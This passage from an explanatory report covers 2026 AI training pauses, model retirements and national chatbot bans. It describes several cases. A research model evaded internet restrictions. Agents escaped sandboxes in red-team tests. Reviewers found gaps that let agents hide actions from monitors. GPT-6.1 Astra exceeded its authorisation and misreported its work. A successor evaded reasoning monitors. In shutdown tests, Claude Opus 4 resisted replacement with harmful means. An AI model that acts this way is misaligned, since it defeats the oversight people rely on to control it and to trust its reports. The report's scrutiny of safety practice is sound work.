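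The new requirements covered isolation, continuous testing and monitoring. Any job that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox, an enclosed space meant to keep that code away from everything else. OpenAI separated the riskier jobs from the internet so that compromising one job or service should not be enough to reach it. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and began using its own models to attack the boundaries in simulated tests.

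The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When something looks wrong, they pass the case to larger and more expensive AI systems, which read the model's reasoning and check its actions for data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

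OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If a run needs 1,000 chips to generate a model's attempts, monitoring takes roughly another 200. Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to OpenAI's total computing, because training also uses chips to adjust the weights.

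OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, had it been running in July. This is plausible, because nobody was running such monitors on those tests. But OpenAI had also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so it was partly testing them on a case whose answer it knew, which made the next incident a fairer test.

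### The incident of 20 September

During a training run, an internal OpenAI research model working on a search task got around a restriction on using the live internet and put questions to a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's incident report, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company had assumed in its safety case (its argument that the run was safe enough to carry out) that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

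The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since the system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run then failed to halt automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether to halt it. Someone did so by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August for serious alerts, half an hour of uncertainty was supposed to be enough reason to halt a run.

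OpenAI's response in September was broader than in July, although the breach was far smaller. It halted "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The July breach had been a surprise, but in September the controls that OpenAI had spent the summer building failed, so it could no longer assume that other runs that relied on those controls were safe. Its decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was separate.

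The incident happened on 20 September, according to OpenAI's incident report. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the same date, citing that report. The date also fits Kahn's statement on Saturday 26 September that the escape happened the previous weekend, and OpenAI's later count of 11 days from the start of the pause to the restart on 1 October. Some news outlets got the date wrong. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* has 2 September, in news agency text that probably lost a zero.

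The wider pause may have lasted slightly less than the 11 days counted from 20 September, because OpenAI says it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to halt everything else.

### A permanent stop inside a temporary one

OpenAI resumed training the other models but abandoned the one that caused the September incident. "We will not resume training this particular model," the company wrote in the incident report, adding that the training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly. It could therefore have argued for continuing, on the grounds that more training would fix the problem.

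OpenAI's sentence covers training and does not promise that anything will be deleted. If the company keeps the partly trained weights, it could technically resume training, and no law or regulator prevents this, so the stop is permanent only by OpenAI's own commitment. Still, giving up a single research model is probably a much smaller loss than keeping a whole class of models idle, and it removes the one system that OpenAI knows has learned to escape. The company could then decide whether to continue its other training based on the state of the controls.

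OpenAI had set two conditions for that remaining work. It would confirm that it had closed the gap, and it would carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had not said what the red-teaming would have to find, or fail to find, before training could resume.

OpenAI tested its research environments by having teams of AI agents try to escape from them. According to OpenAI's post of 23 October, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. They could use these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL training and internal use on 1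 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI also barred internet access for frontier training.

One flaw found in the exercise was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on, and Brotli's maintainers have since released fixed versions. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. With an easy route, safety depends on someone stopping the run in time, which did not happen on 20 September.

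### What outsiders could verify

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from OpenAI. The main exception is a review by two nonprofits that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research. Each sent one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August to examine how it monitored its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the devices the researchers used never left the premises.

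The review found several serious weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents act with all the permissions of the person running them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The reviewers also estimated that the monitors could cover 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from GPT-5.5 and models of equal or greater ability. Even if every monitor worked perfectly, up to a quarter of that traffic would go unmonitored.

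OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not checked the patches. Their review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding that system during the review. The findings therefore describe the conditions that led to the pauses, and provide little evidence of whether OpenAI was ready to restart its largest run on 28 August or the rest of its frontier training on 1 October. No reviewer from either group was responsible for approving a restart.

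The terms of the review limited what the public could learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. Companies have a legitimate worry that outsiders will carry their secrets to a rival, but readers cannot tell whether a gap in the summary protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. The two groups said they expect more transparency in future reviews.

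The two groups had also investigated the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore have a second account of what went wrong in that incident, but nothing comparable for the pauses. The best public evidence that RL training fell in July is OpenAI's chart of its computing use, which the company drew from its own records and published seven weeks later.

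OpenAI has eventually been fairly open about what it stopped and why, and it says it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But it tends to disclose late. It revealed the halt to the long-horizon model weeks after lifting it, and it apparently revealed the two-week RL pause only after that had ended too. It did announce the September halt while it was in force, so the public could at least ask questions. But it resumed training on 1 October and did not say so until 23 October. For those three weeks, twice as long as the pause itself, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought its most capable models were still idle.

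## Models their developers retired or cancelled

Most frontier models go out of service because their developer has replaced them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 versions of Claude that the company retired between November 2024 and November 2026 to free capacity for new releases. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after protests led it to bring the model back. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still lets subscribers use it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

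### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and some paying users grew fond of its warm conversational style. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying customers. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

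OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. OpenAI had meant to retire the model but ended up suspending it only briefly. The withdrawal was easy to reverse because the company still had everything it needed to run the model, and customers had hardly begun to adapt to its absence.

OpenAI announced the second retirement on 29 January 2026. On 13 February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered what people had missed, including better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

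The 0.1 per cent figure may make the loss look smaller than it was. In a service with 100 million daily users (a round number for illustration), it would represent 100,000 people. OpenAI also didn't say whether it had counted free users. It had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so counting people who couldn't use it would lower the share regardless of the model's appeal.

OpenAI made no changes to the API at the time, so developers could still use GPT-4o there. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept the model until 3 April inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task). OpenAI had therefore withdrawn the model from a product while continuing to run it. Individuals could also have used the API, but they would have had to pay per request and find other software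 to chat with the model.

Fifteen days isn't obviously "plenty of notice", especially for people who had asked for more time the previous summer. OpenAI allowed longer for some later retirements, and its *Model Release Notes* lists 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. Enterprise and Edu customers can also switch older models back on for a limited transition period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

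### Claude Opus 3 and the promise to keep weights

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic set out what it would do with the models it retires. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains these terms:

- Anthropic keeps the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".
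- When it retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use. It records the answers, including any preferences about future models.
- It stores the interviews and its own analysis in a post-deployment report, which it keeps with the weights.
- It does not commit itself to acting on the preferences.

Anthropic calls its commitment to store model weights a small and low-cost first step. The company guarantees storage, but access remains at its discretion. The commitment doesn't cover experimental models that staff barely used and the public never saw. It also lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and in the announcement the company names nobody to look after the weights if it fails.

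Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic reports that the model's answers about its retirement were generally neutral, but that they included requests to standardise the interviews and to give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page for people changing models.

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available, which was more than the company had promised. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying claude.ai subscribers can still use the model, and developers can request API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally.

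Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting. The company makes no similar promise for other models. As a rule, requests to a retired model fail, although Anthropic still hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". Its *Model deprecations* page, updated since 23 November 2026, repeats the commitment to preserve weights.

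Anthropic now gives customers less warning before retiring a model than it did for Opus 3. It promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and has given 60 to 62 days in the six rounds of retirements it has announced since December 2025.

| Model and service | Announced | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, Anthropic's platforms | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026, with the exceptions above | 189 days |
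| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026, later in some custom GPTs | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's platforms | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's platforms | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 60 days |

Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. For Fable 5 this is 9 June 2027, a year after its launch. Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of Claude that Google manages follow their own schedules, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running elsewhere.

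### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The company designed the model to do complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had dropped the plan because of internal test results.

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking first. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done, and showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

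GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect. Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. She described a trade-off between safety and other qualities, which could arise here if training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks also rewards it for ignoring limits to finish them. OpenAI's long-horizon model had shown the same combination of persistence and disregard for restrictions earlier in the year.

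Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* described the decision as a pause, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called it a cancellation. "Cancellation" is more accurate for the release, but OpenAI may have continued developing the underlying model. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the base and train it further with reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. By contrast, OpenAI said it would not further train the research model involved in the 20 September incident, which was a different system.

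Customers lost nothing they already had. Most of the loss fell on OpenAI, which gave up a new product just before its developer conference, on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI made the decision itself, but it was under pressure because Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it disclosed the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the model as its most capable for complex professional work. Astra may have come from the GPT-6.1 base, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI's halt to training ended on 1 October, which left less than seven weeks for any further training of that base and the tests that followed.

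GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released instead of GPT-6.1, had mixed test results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes them from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of a closely related problem with how it reported its work. The results don't show that GPT-6.2 is as bad as GPT-6.1, because they compare it with GPT-6, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action.

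GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, so a score equal to its predecessor's is weaker evidence that it is equally safe. Mowshowitz concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. The results don't establish that, but the card gives his worry some support. It reports that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing.

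### What the weights preserve and what they leave out

To restart a model, an operator needs the code that specifies how the weights fit together, software that converts text into tokens and back, a program that serves users' requests, and enough suitable chips, as well as the saved weights themselves. Engineers can save the software or rewrite it later, but the work becomes harder as old libraries stop receiving updates and data centres replace the chips the program was tuned for.

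Readers of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* disagreed about how much it would cost to restart retired models. One suggested that Anthropic do so from time to time, to better satisfy any wish the models have to survive. Another thought this would cost nearly as much as running them permanently. A third replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so running a model once a month would take very little computing power unless the software it depends on proved difficult to reinstall. Occasional restarts would show how difficult that is, and whether the archive works before anyone needs it.

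Customers' software can also stop working with a restored model. Developers used to control how much randomness went into Claude's answers with a setting called temperature, which researchers often set low to make results more repeatable. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error to any request that includes it. An experiment written for an old Claude model might therefore fail on that version even if the model's original weights are restored. For now, researchers can avoid the problem by using earlier versions of the API, which still accept the setting for older models.

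Safety filters also complicate restoring a retired model. Many of them run as separate systems around the model, as Fable 5's classifiers do, so saving the weights doesn't save the filters. A developer that restored a 2024 model with its 2024 filters would expose it to jailbreaks people have discovered since. Current filters would make it safer, but it might refuse requests it used to answer, as Fable 5 did after its return.

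The product around a model changes too. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI dropped canvas, a ChatGPT feature for writing and coding. Paying customers could still use it through older models until OpenAI retired those. OpenAI couldn't restore canvas for the people who relied on it just by reloading an old model's weights.

These difficulties grow with time. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o easily in August 2025 because the service around it had not yet changed. After ten years in storage, the same weights would probably still produce recognisable answers, but the developer would have to rebuild much of the service.

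### What users and researchers lose

People who used GPT-4o for conversation or creative work lost a style they liked, and OpenAI offered them settings that imitate it. Those settings may satisfy someone who wanted a warmer tone, but they do less for someone who was attached to the model itself or had spent many months learning how to get good results from it. Users protesting under the hashtag #keep4o also raised accessibility concerns, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. The protests show that some users cared strongly, but not how many suffered lasting harm.

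Researchers need the original model to check a published result about it. Suppose a 2025 study reported that Claude Opus 4 gave biased answers to a set of legal questions, and a critic wants to repeat the experiment today. Requests to Opus 4 now fail on Anthropic's platforms. The company recommends Opus 4.8 as the replacement, but if Opus 4.8 shows no bias, the critic can't tell whether the original study was wrong or the newer model is less biased.

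Retirement makes some of Anthropic's own safety findings harder for outsiders to check. The company justifies its commitments partly with tests in which Opus 4 took troubling steps to avoid being shut down. It has since retired Opus 4, so outside researchers can no longer repeat those tests through Anthropic's API, though its own staff could because the company kept the weights. Access on request, which Anthropic allows for Opus 3, would let outsiders check such results at a fraction of the cost of a full public service.

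### Why developers retire models anyway

Anthropic's main argument for retiring models is cost. The expense and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models, because even a little-used model needs chips ready to answer requests. If each model needed at least 50 chips (an invented figure), 20 old models would occupy at least 1,000, in addition to those needed for the newest model.

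Keeping old models available also takes staff time. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that every extra model in a consumer product needs user support, evaluation and safety monitoring. Old models may be less safe than their replacements, and people keep looking for ways around their safeguards as long as the models are online. A developer with limited staff can reasonably prefer to protect a few current models well.

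But a developer can spread this cost in different ways. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article asked how the argument fits OpenAI, which the commenter estimated had roughly a hundred models in its API. Opus 3 shows that a company can keep an old model available to people willing to pay or apply for it. Cost explains why a developer can't offer every model to everyone forever. It's a less convincing reason to end all access on a single day, particularly for researchers who need only a few thousand answers.

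### Model welfare and the sceptics

As a further reason for its measures, Anthropic suggests, "most speculatively", that models "might have morally relevant preferences or experiences" that retirement affects. It describes the measures as precautionary and says that providing ways for models to pursue their interests would matter more if stronger evidence emerged.

There is also a safety argument for keeping retired models' weights, and it applies whether or not models feel anything. In fictional test scenarios where Claude Opus 4 was going to be taken offline and replaced, it argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic thinks developers should train models to respond better and also make real retirements less objectionable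 to them. Keeping the weights might help, because a retired model would then lose less. However, the announcement reports no test of whether telling a model about the commitment improves its behaviour.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. It also expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company promised to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them, and rarely veto any.

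The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* makes the usual objection in its title. Language models learn from human writing, including farewells and reflections on death, so a fitting answer about retirement is to be expected whether or not the model experiences anything. The interviewers also influence the result, as they did when they proposed the blog. Anthropic concedes part of this, calling interviews an imperfect method because the setting and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

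Even if models have interests, storing their weights might not serve those interests. If a model's interest is in continuing to run, archived weights don't satisfy it, though they leave open the possibility of running the model again. Mowshowitz applauds Anthropic's commitments, which he says go further than anything he has seen at other laboratories, but he also wants practical ways to preserve some access to the models.

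The sceptics' objection is a stronger argument against the blog than against keeping the weights. Storing weights is cheap, so even a small chance that models have interests could justify it, and it benefits users and researchers either way. Keeping every old model in service would cost far more, and retirement interviews are too weak as evidence to justify that expense. The main argument for continued access therefore has to be that some people still need the models.

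## National bans on chatbots and how they ended

Regulators in Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have acted against chatbots already in use in their countries. The companies held the weights and ran the servers abroad, so a regulator could only order the company to stop serving local users or have local networks block the service. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT there for four weeks in 2023. Its January 2025 order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek appears to be still in force. The three Southeast Asian governments blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 and had all restored access by 1 February.

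### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It might also have revealed names, email addresses and, for paying subscribers, the last four digits and expiry date of a credit card. The Garante opened an investigation and soon had wider concerns, which its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024) recounts. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI also didn't check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

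On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy and offering to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

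On 3 April OpenAI asked for a meeting, and its leaders spoke to the Garante by video two days later. The company then asked the Garante to lift the order, and on 11 April the regulator replied with nine conditions (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven before ChatGPT could return.

| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
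| 1. Explain publicly how it uses personal data for training, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
| 2. Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for Europeans and an email address |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or have the data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
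| 4. Show the privacy notice before registration, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interest", which the GDPR allows as an alternative to consent |
| 6. Let users opt out of training | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
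| 7. Ask users their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Refused accounts to under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to begin by 30 September | Sent a list of options, then chose an outside company |
| 9. Run an information campaign in Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper items without the Garante's agreement |

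OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and it reopened ChatGPT to Italians that day, 29 days after the order. ANSA (2023) reported that the Garante cited the extra information for users and non-users and the easier ways to exercise their rights. The regulator had only suspended its order, however, and could still intervene if the measures proved inadequate.

The Garante was somewhat lenient. Its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023), had said new users would have to declare they were over 18, but OpenAI let in teenagers who ticked a box confirming parental consent. OpenAI also offered a way to complain about false information but no reliable way to correct the model's later answers.

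The seven conditions concerned notices, forms, sign-up screens and the legal grounds that OpenAI cited. None required the company to change the model, which helps to explain how it could meet them in 17 days. The harder question of whether OpenAI had lawfully trained its models on personal data was still unresolved when the service resumed.

### The dispute after ChatGPT's return

The last two conditions caused more trouble. For the information campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and placed notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It also published a web page and proposed a video with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on television and radio. In June the Garante replied that these plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely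 to reach enough people, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

In September 2023, OpenAI chose the British company Yoti to check users' ages. Users could show an identity document or take a selfie, from which Yoti would estimate their age with an average error of 1.79 years. That error makes it hard to tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, so the selfie could not enforce the minimum age of 13 very precisely.

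In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Among other things, it said OpenAI had no legal basis for training, did not verify users' ages and had not run the earlier campaign properly. The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it a year later. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante had by then removed the decision from its website.

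The court ruled only on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator for its cross-border business. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations, but the court held that it should have passed the whole case to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that the alleged violations remain unresolved and predicts that the Irish regulator will take them up.

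The ban led OpenAI to give Italians better notices and some ways to object, and to open the objection forms to other Europeans. Three years later, it had not led to a ruling on whether the training was legal. The Garante would find it harder to repeat the order against OpenAI today. National regulators can still take urgent provisional measures under the GDPR, but Ireland's regulator leads on ordinary cases, and the European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models.

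### DeepSeek's app and website

DeepSeek's app became available worldwide on 15 January 2025, and people downloaded it millions of times within days. After a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, the Garante asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and on what legal basis. It gave the company 20 days to reply, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users'*.

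DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. In its press release of 30 January, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the regulator Garante Privacy called this answer entirely unsatisfactory and announced an immediate order against DeepSeek's two companies.

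The DeepSeek order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), used the same GDPR power as the ChatGPT order but imposed a "definitive" limitation rather than a provisional one. The Garante found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek also stored users' data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU. The regulator set no conditions for restarting the service. Although it called the limitation definitive, it also described the measure as urgent pending its investigation and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end.

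The DeepSeek order was almost certainly still in force in the summer of 2026. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of its annual report published on 2 July, lists the limitation on DeepSeek among the year's main interventions and mentions no end to it. In mid-August the Garante's web page for the order linked to no later decision, whereas its page for the ChatGPT order links to the statement on the service's return and to later steps in that case. The Garante also doesn't seem to have published a result of the DeepSeek investigation.

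The Garante's order did not take DeepSeek's chatbot offline. On the day it issued the order, the regulator found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's Italian stores but the website still worked. Registered users could log in, and new users could try to register, although DeepSeek said cyberattacks were slowing registration.

In a decision from the end of 2025, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, said that DeepSeek's chat page had been accessible from Italy since 2 November 2023 and that DeepSeek had removed its app voluntarily. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had addressed its order to DeepSeek and did not tell Italian internet providers to block the site. It could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to enforce against a company with no offices outside China. The order also could not affect copies of DeepSeek's open models that people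 had already downloaded.

As a result, the order is legally permanent but weak in practice. The website did the same job as the app, so Italians who wanted the chatbot lost only some convenience. The Garante wanted to protect Italians' data, but everyone who kept using the website still sent data to China.

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok often complied, and the images spread on X. On 10 January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed the next day and the Philippines several days later.

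| Country | Block | Access restored | What ended the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | A letter from X setting out steps to prevent misuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Extra safety measures, which the regulator said X had put in place |
| Philippines | Mid-January | By 23 January | An undertaking to remove the image-manipulation tools |

Malaysia's communications regulator had written to X and xAI before the block, and complained that their replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. It said the restriction would last until the companies had effective safeguards. This condition was much looser than the Garante's list, but it was clear what kind of output had to stop. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. That change can't be credited to the three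 governments alone, because regulators in Europe and elsewhere were also demanding it.

The undertakings were not proof that the problem was gone. Indonesia reserved the right to restore its block if it found new violations, and Malaysia promised to keep monitoring the service. Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested Grok in mid-January and late January. Both times, it produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even when they said that the people shown had not consented. X may have applied different filters in Southeast Asia, so the tests don't establish that Grok did the same there, but they suggest that a company's announcement was a poor basis for restoring access without repeated tests.

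People could also get around the blocks. Internet providers can stop a customer's device from finding a website, but a virtual private network (VPN) avoids this by sending the connection through another country. Grok was also built into X, which stayed online.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, instead warned people who use services such as Grok and ChatGPT to make fake images or voices of others that they might be breaking the law. It ordered a provisional stop only for Clothoff, an app whose main purpose is to produce fake nudes. A warning leaves a general chatbot available for other uses, but it relies on the people misusing the chatbot to stop.

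### What the ban on ChatGPT did to Italian users

Italy's ban on ChatGPT began suddenly and applied only there, so economists could compare Italians with similar people in other countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) collected hourly data on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Some users were in Italy, and the rest were in European countries where ChatGPT stayed available.

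The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unaffected people from the change among affected ones. In an invented example, Italian developers' output falls from 100 units a day to 55, while output elsewhere rises from 100 to 105. The researchers would attribute a loss of 50 units a day to the ban, which is the fall of 45 plus the rise of 5 they assume would have happened without it.

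Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They also compared Italy's daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with those of a "synthetic" Italy. This was a weighted mix of other countries whose combined figures had closely matched Italy's before the ban. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose significantly more in the real Italy.

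Their explanation is that developers lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then worked normally again. This is plausible, but the figures for searches and Tor connections are national totals, so they can't show whether the developers whose output recovered were the people using the tools. Some may have switched to Microsoft's Bing, which offered a chatbot based on an OpenAI model, or gone back to working without a chatbot.

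A fall by half is also surprisingly large, given that the tool was only four months old and many programmers didn't yet use it. Because the estimate is based on two days, anything else that affected Italian developers on those days could have skewed it. GitHub activity is an imperfect measure of work, since a programmer can spend a productive day without uploading anything.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same economists, found more mixed results in a larger sample. It examined the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured quality as well as quantity. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Before the ban, beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes or accepting code they couldn't check. Either way,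 the first study's figure of 50 per cent is not a safe estimate of how much a ban reduces programmers' output in general.

Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni (2023) looked at share prices instead, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. They found that Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9 per cent lower during the ban than less exposed companies. Investors didn't know in early April that the ban would end within the month, and they may also have expected Italy to restrict other AI tools. The estimate therefore combines the loss from a month without ChatGPT with fear of longer or broader restrictions.

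All three studies examine a chatbot in 2023, when few businesses had built it into their products. A similar ban today could interrupt automated systems that run without a person present to install a VPN, so the quick recovery in 2023 is weak evidence that such a ban would cause little disruption.

### Why some orders ended within weeks

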